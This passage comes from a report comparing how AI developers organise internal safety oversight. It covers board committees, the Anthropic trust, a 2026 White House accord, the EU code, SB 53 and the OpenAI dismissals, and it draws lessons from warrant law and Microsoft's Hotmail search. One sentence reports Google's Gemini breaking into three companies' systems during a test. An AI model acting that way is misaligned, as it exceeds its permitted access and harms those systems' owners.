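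The trust's greatest formal power is to elect and remove a majority of the board, though it can't dismiss the chief executive directly. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and other shareholders, among whom the founders hold a majority of votes, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, whose seat completes the majority, but appointing or removing that director needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. In a dispute with the trust, the founders might therefore be able to block the director whose vote would settle it.

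Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is to sit on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic eligible for this exemption, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. The board also has a safety and risk committee with two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Neither works in Anthropic's management.

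Anthropic can also change the scaling policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no vote even on changes to its own new powers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes from the ease of amendment that the whole policy depends on trusting the company. That is slightly overstated, because Anthropic must publish each change and log the differences, which makes it difficult to weaken the policy quietly, though the company could still do so openly.

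### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind reviews its models through councils of senior staff. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers severe risks from its most capable models, corporate governance bodies are to approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. The framework's examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

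Google DeepMind has described the Responsibility and Safety Council as co-chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice-president of responsibility, Helen King. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, has led the AGI Safety Council. All three have enough authority to stop a project, but they are also executives of the organisation that builds the models. The framework does not protect them from dismissal or separate their pay from the company's success. Google's own council may be more independent, since its remit extends beyond the laboratory.

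It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the councils' oversight works. In September 2026, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. The councils may have known about the intrusions and acted on them months before the disclosure, but their deliberations are private.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, had less on paper. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relied on "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing a particular danger such as the misuse of Grok for cyber attacks. This makes it clear whom to blame, which is useful. But a risk owner manages a risk, and the framework set up no separate officer or board committee to check how well the owners were doing.

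### What the White House accord requires

The voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, would commit every signatory to having such a check, but only two of its four layers call for independence. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord requires the company to use an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and an "independent committee of the board of directors". The first layer, the controls themselves, must monitor models during training and deployment and keep them from breaking into other systems. To check those controls, the company only has to "empower an internal team".

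The team gains a route to the directors because the committee is to receive the team's reports. But a reporting line is only one part of independence, and the accord leaves appointment, pay, budget and dismissal to each company. A company could keep its promise while staffing the team with product engineers and letting the head of product set their bonuses.

The accord is also vague about the independence it calls for. It sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it and, within limits, how. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not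 sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls on its models. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have the independent board committees meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord.

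A company can form an oversight team in under four weeks by giving existing safety staff a new title, but that is very little time to move them out of the product reporting line, decide who can dismiss them and find an auditor that has no other business with the company. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees that could take on the work. A company that has relied on risk owners would have to change more to meet the accord's requirements.

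### Commitment 8 and California's SB 53

The European Union has asked for more separation. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

In Commitment 8 of that chapter, signatories promise to define who is responsible for the gravest risks at every level of the company. The code closely follows the Three Lines Model in dividing the work into four responsibilities: overseeing the company's risk management, owning each risk, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving the directors assurance that the whole process is adequate.

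The code then describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate. A board committee or another suitable independent body provides oversight. The executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks they create. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business activities that may produce them. The arrangement is less demanding for smaller companies.

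That condition is the clearest requirement for independence from the product line in any of these rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would have trouble meeting it while also overseeing model development. Anthropic isn't necessarily in breach, because it could give the code's monitoring role to a different executive. A signatory may also satisfy the commitment another way and argue that its arrangement works as well.

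Commitment 8 also requires signatories to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which addresses the risk of a company withholding resources from a team whose findings are unwelcome. It also lists signs of a healthy culture, including incentives and "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risks, so that they have less reason to play those risks down. The code sets no minimum term of office and no rule on who may dismiss them.

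California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires much less structure. Since January 2026, companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its own processes, so a developer could comply by describing a team that reports to the head of product.

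However, the law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A promise of independence in that framework would therefore be enforceable for as long as it stayed there. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which names no responsible officer, as its Californian document. Anthropic covers the law's requirements in separate compliance documents and describes its scaling policy as voluntary. Both companies have thus put their most detailed promises about who decides in documents other than the ones they publish to satisfy the law. They may have good reasons, since companies can more easily improve a voluntary policy, although they can also more easily weaken it.

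SB 53 does more to protect individual employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing information that they reasonably believe shows a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

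The protection depends on who receives the information. The statute lists the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not journalists or outside evaluators.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported the competing accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

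The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, an outside evaluator, was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

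Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule on confidential information while doing what they thought their work required, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule in good faith and still frightened their colleagues. A company needs such rules because details of how its models work would be valuable to competitors and thieves. One of the better tests of OpenAI's account would be whether it would have treated a product engineer the same way, but an outsider can't tell.

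Protection from dismissal is meant for disputes like this one, in which a company has a plausible reason to remove someone but may also have an ulterior motive. The IIA requires the board to authorise the removal of an audit head but not of other audit staff, and many companies would find it absurd to have directors approve every dismissal. But neither of OpenAI's published frameworks gives the Safety and Security Committee, or anyone else outside management, a role in dismissing safety staff of any rank. A review by the committee would have taken little effort and might have made the company's account easier to believe.

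California's SB 53 may not protect the three researchers. They may well count as the kind of employee the act covers, but METR is not among its listed recipients, and a conversation with an evaluator about a model's weaknesses may not involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. The researchers might have other claims under employment law.

Safety researchers will face a greater risk of being faulted for what they disclose if developers give outsiders more access. Dario Amodei's November essay called for evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", who could assess safety practices for themselves. These evaluators will learn much of what they know by talking to staff. Unless a company writes down in advance what its safety researchers may tell them, a manager who was not present could later decide that a researcher said too much.

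### The developers compared

The table compares the four developers on the main parts of independence. "Not in framework" means the developer's safety framework does not cover the point, although another document might. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews risks internally | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils of senior staff | Risk owners |
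| Separate from model development | Not in framework | No, if Kaplan still holds the post | Only partly | Not in framework |
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and the officer | Governance bodies | Not in framework |
| Protection from dismissal | None in framework | None for the officer; staff who report breaches have protection from retaliation | Not in framework | Not in framework |
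| Pay separate from product success | Not public | No; the officer holds shares | Not in framework | Not in framework |
| Check from outside management | Board committee can halt a release | Trust can require outside review and elect directors | Not in framework | Not in framework |

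## What a judicial warrant requires and what each requirement does

Modern warrant law grew largely out of opposition to general warrants, which let officials search or arrest people without specifying whom or what they were looking for. In 1763, Lord Halifax, a British secretary of state, ordered his messengers to find the unnamed authors, printers and publishers of an issue of *The North Briton*, a paper that had attacked the government. The messengers decided for themselves whom to arrest and detained dozens of people.

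Halifax had issued a narrower warrant the year before. It named John Entick, who wrote for another opposition paper, but it allowed the messengers to take all his books and papers. Naming a suspect does little to limit a search if the searchers can take everything the suspect owns. The messengers spent about four hours in his house, breaking locks and reading what they found. Entick sued, and in *Entick v Carrington* (1765) the court ruled that the messengers had trespassed. Lord Camden, the chief justice, could find no statute or precedent that gave a secretary of state this power, and he rejected the argument that the government needed it.

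Customs officers in the American colonies had similarly open-ended powers to search for smuggled goods. The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It allows a warrant only "upon probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and the warrant must describe the place to search and the people or things to seize. The text does not mention a judge, but courts added the rule that somebody neutral must decide whether to issue the warrant.

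Scholars disagree about whether the Fourth Amendment was meant to encourage warrants. At common law, people could sue officials who searched their homes, but a valid warrant protected the officials. *Taking Warrants Seriously* (Bar-Gill and Friedman, 2012) describes a theory that the framers therefore saw warrants as a threat and wanted to restrict them, but it calls the history behind this theory shaky. A warrant does protect the searcher as well as the person searched, and an AI developer's reviewers might want written authorisation for the same reason, to show that they opened a customer's conversation because their job required it and not out of curiosity.

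### A neutral decision-maker

In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the US Supreme Court rejected a warrant because the person who signed it was running the investigation. After the murder of a 14-year-old girl in 1964, New Hampshire's attorney general took personal charge of the police inquiry, and he later led the prosecution. During the inquiry, he met with the officers and they agreed that they had enough evidence against a suspect. The police chief then applied for a warrant to search the suspect's car, and the attorney general signed it as a justice of the peace, which state law allowed.

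The state argued that any magistrate would have approved the search on the same evidence. The court considered this irrelevant and treated the search as if there had been no warrant. Without accusing the attorney general of bad faith, it disqualified all police and prosecutors because they cannot be neutral about their own investigations. This avoided having to examine each official's state of mind. The practice was common in New Hampshire at the time. A police chief testified at the trial that his department never went outside its own ranks for a warrant, because some of its captains were justices of the peace.

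To be neutral in the sense of *Coolidge*, a decision-maker at an AI developer must be independent of the oversight staff as well as the product line. A team that product managers cannot influence may still be too eager to search, because its job is to find problems. If the head of that team approves its requests to read logs, the arrangement resembles the one in *Coolidge*.

Money can also compromise the decision. The justice of the peace who approved a search of John Connally's house in Georgia had no salary. He received $5 for each search warrant he issued and nothing for refusing one, and had issued about 10,000 search and arrest warrants since the start of 1973. He admitted that the fee entered his mind when he considered an application, and said this was only human nature. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that the system gave him a direct financial interest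 in issuing warrants, disagreeing with Georgia's highest court, which had thought $5 was too little to matter.

The court relied partly on *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), about a mayor who also judged traffic cases. The village depended on the fines for a major part of its income, though the mayor did not personally profit from them. An AI company's executives are in a position closer to this mayor's. An executive on a fixed salary may still be a poor judge of whether to withdraw a model if they are responsible for its revenue.

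The decision-maker doesn't have to be a judge, or even a lawyer. Tampa, Florida, let municipal court clerks issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the US Supreme Court upheld this because the clerks worked under judges' supervision and could decide whether there was probable cause in such cases. The court left open whether a state could give this power to someone entirely outside the judicial branch. An AI developer might find it harder to get a competent decision-maker than a neutral one. A person far enough from both the product line and the oversight team to be impartial may not understand why a pattern of requests suggests someone is trying to copy a model.

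A person can also lose their neutrality by taking part in the search. In *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), a town justice signed a warrant for an adult bookshop, then went there with the police and spent hours deciding what they should seize. The officers filled in the list of items afterwards, and the warrant grew from two pages to 16. The US Supreme Court held that the justice had effectively joined the police.

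### Probable cause on oath

Probable cause is a low standard. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the US Supreme Court described it as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. The officer doesn't have to show that the search is more likely than not to find evidence, but does have to provide facts. In *Nathanson v. United States* (1933), a customs agent swore that he had cause to suspect, and did believe, that a house contained smuggled liquor, but he didn't explain why. The Court rejected the warrant because a magistrate who receives only the officer's conclusion has nothing to evaluate.

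The oath makes a named person responsible for those facts. Since *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant who shows that an officer lied, or was reckless about the truth, can have the warrant thrown out if the remaining facts would not have justified it. This helps deter false statements, but the defendant can challenge them only after the search. When deciding whether to issue the warrant, the magistrate usually hears only from the officer's side and has no easy way to check the officer's account.

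Police shot Breonna Taylor dead in her Louisville home in March 2020. Officers had lied to obtain the warrant for the home, according to investigations cited in *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025). Taylor was not a suspect in the police investigation. The judge reportedly signed five warrants in 12 minutes, all allowing police to enter without knocking.

The person who takes the oath may also have little first-hand knowledge. The Institute for Justice (2025), a public-interest law firm, is challenging a precedent that it says allows magistrates to issue warrants on unsubstantiated hearsay. The same weakness could arise at an AI developer. An employee who reports that a classifier flagged a conversation can vouch for the flag but not for whether the user did anything wrong. The person deciding would also need to know how often the classifier makes mistakes.

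### Particularity

In 1997, Jeff Groh, a federal firearms agent, applied for a warrant to search Joseph Ramirez's ranch in Montana for illegal weapons, including a rocket launcher. The application listed the weapons, but Groh described the house in the space on the warrant form meant for that list. The magistrate signed the form anyway. Officers searched the ranch and found no illegal weapons.

In *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the warrant was so obviously defective that Groh could not claim the immunity that often protects officials from lawsuits. The application listed the weapons sought, but that did not make up for their absence from the warrant. Nor did it matter that the agents may have searched only for those weapons, since the warrant did not limit them to that. The family also could not tell from the warrant what the agents were allowed to take. A company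 would leave the same gap if it answered a detailed request with a one-word approval.

It is harder to write a specific warrant for digital records because the relevant files are mixed with irrelevant ones, often under unhelpful names. Since 2009, US federal rules have let investigators seize a whole computer and search it for the relevant files later. *Digital Searches, the Fourth Amendment, and the Magistrates' Revolt* calls this a partial solution. Investigators can search thoroughly, but they end up holding a great deal that the warrant does not cover.

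Sometimes investigators can't name a suspect. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in May 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to provide location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google then gave police more information about fewer people at each step, until it provided three names.

In *United States v. Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court held that obtaining these records was a search. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant described each stage specifically enough, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Justice Jackson would have ruled the search unconstitutional because no judge supervised the narrowing and the process gave Google and the police too much discretion.

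An AI developer's oversight team will often be in a similar position. It may know what kind of misuse it is looking for but not which user is responsible. By Justice Jackson's reasoning, the team would need another approval, beyond the one at the start, before it moved from studying anonymous patterns to reading a named person's conversations.

Federal officers must carry out a warrant within 14 days. After the search, they must leave a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took, and return the warrant to the court with the list. The owner and the judge can then compare what happened with what the warrant allowed.

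A court may exclude evidence from an unlawful search at trial, though it will usually admit evidence that officers obtained by relying in good faith on a defective warrant. A company has no real equivalent of exclusion. If its staff discover a dangerous flaw by reading logs without permission, it can discipline them, but it would be foolish to ignore the flaw.

Police may search without a warrant in an emergency, but they must show that the emergency existed. In *Coolidge*, the police had known for some time that the car might be important, and officers were guarding the house when they arrested the suspect. The court therefore saw no reason they could not have waited for a valid warrant.

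### Inspection without individual suspicion

Safety inspectors often look for problems that nobody suspects yet, so they can't be expected to have evidence against a particular person. Roland Camara refused to let San Francisco housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court agreed that the inspectors needed a warrant if he refused, but it said they could get one without a reason to think that anything was wrong in his home. They could rely instead on reasonable standards for inspecting a whole area, based on such things as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection.

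The standards replace the requirement of suspicion with limits on which buildings inspectors can choose. If inspectors must visit every building on a street, they can't single out someone they dislike. An AI developer could justify reading a random sample of conversations in the same way, provided someone other than the reader set the sampling rule beforehand.

Businesses in closely regulated trades receive less protection from warrantless searches. New York law let police inspect vehicle dismantlers' yards without a warrant. Officers visiting Joseph Burger's junkyard learned that he had no licence or record of his stock, then searched the yard and found stolen vehicles. The US Supreme Court upheld the search in *New York v. Burger* (1987), but it required the statute to serve some of a warrant's functions. The statute had to give owners notice that inspections would happen and what they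 would cover, and it had to limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

This is a form of standing access, like the access an internal audit charter gives auditors. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, thought the police had used an administrative inspection to look for evidence of crime. Any standing power carries this risk, because its holder can use it for a purpose that the people who granted it did not intend.

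In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck the ordinance down because hotels had no opportunity to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they had to comply.

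Under the court's ruling, police could issue a written demand themselves, without a warrant or even suspicion, and a neutral official would become involved only if the hotel objected. Officers could guard the register if they feared that the hotel would alter it in the meantime. This procedure would add little delay in ordinary cases, since the court expected most hotels to comply without objecting. It would also suit an AI developer whose business customers hold their own logs, because those customers can object, unlike an individual user who doesn't know about an inspection.

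*O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987) is the closest of these cases to an internal investigation. Officials at a California state hospital were investigating Magno Ortega, a psychiatrist employed there, for suspected misconduct. While he was on leave, they searched his office and took personal items, including a Valentine's card. They boxed his papers without making a formal inventory.

The US Supreme Court held that a work-related search like this had to be reasonable, but did not require a warrant or probable cause. A search was reasonable if the employer had good grounds to start it and went no further than its purpose justified. The leading opinion reasoned that employers could not run an office efficiently if they needed a warrant whenever they wanted a file from someone's desk. The court sent the case back because it did not know enough about why the officials had searched.

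The standard is flexible, but nobody applies it until after the search, and a missing inventory makes it harder to apply. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a police department was more careful. To find out whether its monthly limit on officers' pager messages was too low, it obtained two months of one officer's messages and removed those he had sent off duty before an investigator read them. The court held that the search was reasonable.

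### Written authorisation without a judge

The European Commission can inspect a company's offices for evidence of a cartel under its own written decision. Regulation 1/2003 requires the decision to state the subject and purpose of the inspection, when it will begin, the penalties for obstructing it, and the company's right to challenge it in the EU's courts. The Commission investigates the case, signs the decision and may later impose any fine, so the process would fail the test in *Coolidge*. Inspectors need a national court's permission to search a private home, however.

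Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, argued that the Commission should have obtained a judge's permission before inspecting its offices. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that review afterwards was sufficient, but it annulled the last two of the three inspection decisions. Before the first inspection, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion that the first decision did not mention. They found documents about it, which the Commission used to justify another inspection. The court thereby stopped the Commission from using an inspection on one subject as a pretext for investigating another.

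The court also checks that the Commission had good evidence when it signed an inspection decision. In 2023, it annulled decisions to inspect the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché because the Commission had relied on supplier interviews that it had not properly recorded.

Before the Commission starts an inspection, it has to state the subject in writing and collect its evidence. Otherwise the court would have nothing to compare the inspection with. An AI developer that does not want to ask an outsider for permission could copy this approach, but it would need someone who could overrule the oversight team later.

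Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission has been able to use similar powers over providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. It must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If that information is not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. The request must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines.

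Article 93 covers the most drastic measures, allowing the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article does not list what the request must contain, but Article 94 applies safeguards from EU product law. These require an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, to give the company at least 10 working days to respond beforehand.

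A provider that fails to comply with any of these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These articles govern the Commission's requests to a developer and set no requirements for the developer's own staff to meet before they open a log or switch off a model.

### Private searches and police demands

US constitutional law doesn't require companies to get a warrant for searches they carry out without government involvement. After a company dismissed J. C. McDowell, one of its managers, its representatives took over his office, broke into his desk and blew open his safes. Some of the private papers they took reached the Justice Department. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply because no government official had taken part in the seizure, and that prosecutors could use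 the papers. McDowell could still sue the people who had taken them. Some companies, including Microsoft, have since voluntarily adopted their own versions of a warrant.

*United States v. Jacobsen* limited what the government can do with the results of a private search. After Federal Express staff opened a torn parcel, federal agents could look, without a warrant, at what the staff had already seen, but a significantly wider search might need one.

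In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court applied that limit to a search by software. Google's systems had matched four of a user's email attachments to known images of child abuse and reported them automatically. No Google employee had opened the attachments, so the court held that a police investigator needed a warrant to look at them. Other federal appeals courts have ruled the opposite way in similar cases. The courts disagree about whether a software match is equivalent to a person viewing the file, a question that AI developers also face when they decide which kinds of inspection need approval.

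The rules are stricter when the police ask a developer for somebody's chatbot records. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for both a user's prompts and the model's responses, because they count as the contents of electronic communications. Federal investigators have obtained warrants for records from OpenAI and xAI. The application for the OpenAI warrant cited the act, although Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have reused a template.

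OpenAI's policy is to release users' content to law enforcement only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is less clear because it mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants AI companies to go further by fighting bulk demands in court and warning users before handing anything over.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations. Before the Court decided *Chatrie*, Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reported that a panel of privacy specialists thought the amendment should protect them, partly because people tell chatbots about their health and relationships. The panel also warned that a court might consider a conversation less private if several companies' tools had access to it. In *Chatrie*, the Court held that people can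 keep a constitutional interest in data held by a technology company. This strengthens the case for protecting chatbot conversations, but *Chatrie* concerned location records.

As a result, a user may have more formal protection from a detective than from the developer's employees. A detective usually has to persuade a judge to issue a warrant, whereas an employee may need only a manager's approval or a standing permission.

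### Do warrants prevent bad searches?

Copying the warrant process is worthwhile only if it improves decisions. De Figueiredo and colleagues examined 33,465 warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted through Utah's electronic system between March 2017 and January 2020. Of the applications that officers didn't withdraw, judges approved over 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

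The median approved application was 979 words long, which would take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, though some of it was standard text. De Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the applications they approved.

The judges did not approve every application automatically. They spent a median of nearly seven minutes on the applications they refused, longer than on those they approved. Some judges approved almost every application, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Several police officers said in interviews that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty.

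De Figueiredo and colleagues also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found that several had very thin justifications. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an application of nearly 2,700 words for a night-time search without knocking. Another took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant did not name the phone's owner or say where it was, so as written it covered anybody's phone that fitted the description. As in *Groh*, the error seems to have started with the wrong information in a box on a form.

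The Utah Judiciary disputes the findings. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that it had pointed out errors in the data almost a year before publication, and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. Part of the disagreement may be about which average to use. De Figueiredo and colleagues' own mean was about nine minutes, even after they removed outliers, because a minority of reviews took much longer than the rest. A mean of 12 minutes could therefore be correct even if most reviews took only a few minutes.

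A greater problem is that nobody knows how many of the applications deserved approval, as de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge. Bar-Gill and Friedman argued in 2012 that a high approval rate reveals little about how carefully magistrates work. Officers who expect a careful review won't submit weak applications, so a strict magistrate and a lax one could approve the same proportion. An AI developer that approved 98% of its oversight team's requests would face the same uncertainty. To resolve it, the company would need to know which searches staff considered and decided not to request.

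Bar-Gill and Friedman also think that writing down reasons improves officers' decisions even if the magistrate is careless, because it makes officers stop and think. They cite psychological research in which people who had to explain their decisions to someone else tended to be less biased. In one experiment, litigants who had to make the other side's arguments became less self-serving and more likely to settle. But explaining helps less once people have committed to a position, because they tend to use the explanation to defend it.

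The policing evidence comes from Pittsburgh, which introduced strict reporting of police searches under a court-enforced settlement. Searches fell considerably, while crime rates did not seem to change meaningfully. This is encouraging for a company that wants the benefits of written reasons without a judge, but it is only one city, and officers working under such a settlement may have been more cautious for other reasons.

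If the effort of applying deters weak requests, making applications easier could weaken that deterrent. Pearl argues in *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* (2025) that this has happened. Police once had to prepare papers, travel to a courthouse and answer a judge's questions, but many can now apply by phone. Pearl reports that judges approve over 98% of electronic applications, compared with 92% of traditional ones.

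Pearl may be right about the number of weak applications, but magistrates were reviewing warrants hastily before the software existed. Richard Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985, and the median lasted two minutes and 12 seconds. Meeting the officer in person evidently did not make magistrates take much longer.

De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that a minimum review time would help, since a judge could let the time pass without reading any more carefully. They suggest having another judge audit a random sample of decisions. They also recommend telling judges how long their reviews take. Judges they spoke to were shocked to hear that anyone had approved a warrant in under a minute.

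## Companies that made their own rules for searching customers' data

In March 2014, Microsoft announced its own process, modelled on warrants, for searching customers' email. Eight days later, it decided to leave the most contentious kind of search to the police. AI developers now face the same problem in deciding how to authorise searches of their logs.

### The Hotmail search

In September 2012, Microsoft's security team received a tip that an anonymous French blogger had some of the company's secret source code. The code came from a software kit that could help hackers understand how Microsoft used product keys, which unlock paid copies of its programs. The blogger had written to the tipster from an account on Hotmail, Microsoft's own email service. After Microsoft confirmed the code was its own, its Office of Legal Compliance approved "content pulls" from the account on September 7,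 according to an FBI complaint quoted by Nakashima (2014) in *Microsoft says it snooped on Hotmail to track leak*.

The emails led Microsoft to Alex Kibkalo, a Microsoft software architect in Lebanon, who had sent the blogger fixes for Windows 8 RT before their public release. Microsoft also searched instant messages between the two and files in Kibkalo's cloud storage. It gave the FBI its findings in July 2013, about ten months after the search. The public found out in March 2014, when the FBI accused Kibkalo of stealing trade secrets. Nobody had accused the blogger of a crime.

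In *Strengthening our policies for investigations* (2014), Microsoft said that lawyers separate from the investigating team had reviewed the case in 2012 and found evidence about as strong as a court would require. For future searches, a separate legal team would have to conclude that there was enough evidence of a crime to justify a court order, if a court could issue one. Microsoft would then submit the evidence to an outside lawyer who had been a federal judge, and would search only if that lawyer agreed. A lawyer would supervise the search to keep it to the matter under investigation. The company would also publish the number of searches and of accounts affected.

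Microsoft said it already required a separate legal review and limited the scope of searches, so the main additions were the former judge and the published counts. The counts would have been useful, because customers can't otherwise learn how often a company reads private mail, and a sudden rise would prompt questions. But a count can't show whether any particular search was justified.

### Why the search was lawful

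The U.S. Stored Communications Act makes it a crime to access stored messages without authorisation, with up to five years in prison for a first offence committed for commercial advantage. But the provider exception in section 2701(c)(1) exempts conduct authorised by the provider of the service, so a company can authorise its own access to messages stored on its service.

In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court applied the exception to an insurer that had searched its own server for a user's old emails. FindLaw's *Employers Do Not Violate the ECPA by Accessing Employee E-mails* explains that the insurer qualified because the messages were on a system it administered. The same court applied the exception to Hotmail in *Bansal v. Microsoft Hotmail* (2008). Akhil Bansal, who had been convicted over illegal online sales of medicines, sued Microsoft for giving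 his emails to the government. The court held that Microsoft was exempt because it provided the account. Microsoft had also been obeying court orders, which would have protected it anyway.

The act restricts a company more when it shares a customer's messages than when its own employees read them. A provider that serves the public may not reveal the contents of stored messages to outsiders, including the police, unless an exception applies. For example, it may do so if a sender or recipient consents, if it needs to protect its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. If the act covers chatbot records, as Pfefferkorn argues, AI developers would probably benefit from the same provider exception.

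Microsoft also relied on its terms of service, which allowed it to access people's communications to protect its rights or property. The EFF (2014) pointed out that the terms also allowed access to enforce the user agreement, which a user could breach by emailing something that violated Microsoft's code of conduct. The code banned links to nudity "in non-human forms such as cartoons", so a link to a Peanuts strip was arguably a violation because Snoopy is unclothed.

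The EFF assumed that Microsoft didn't read people's mail for such reasons, but a permission this broad hardly limits the company. An AI developer with similar terms would have legal cover for almost any inspection and no guidance on which ones its staff should make.

### Could a court have authorised it?

Microsoft mainly argued that courts do not "issue orders authorizing someone to search themselves", because nobody needs an order for that. It said no court process applied to information on its own servers, even when it had strong evidence. It intended a former judge to be the nearest substitute for a court.

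Microsoft was right that it needed no court order to look at its own servers. But the messages belonged to a customer, so it was not only searching itself, and it said in the same statement that Hotmail email should be private.

The claim that no court process applied was true only while Microsoft acted alone. A private company can't apply for a search warrant, but the police can, and they had served warrants on Hotmail for Bansal's account. The EFF argued that if Microsoft's lawyers thought there was probable cause, they should have passed the tip to the FBI and let it apply for a warrant. The disclosure rules would probably not have prevented Microsoft from doing so, since the tipster had received the blogger's messages and could have consented. Microsoft said it had worked with law enforcement agencies in several countries and that a court had ordered the search of a home in the same investigation.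 It didn't say whether the police were already involved when it searched the account.

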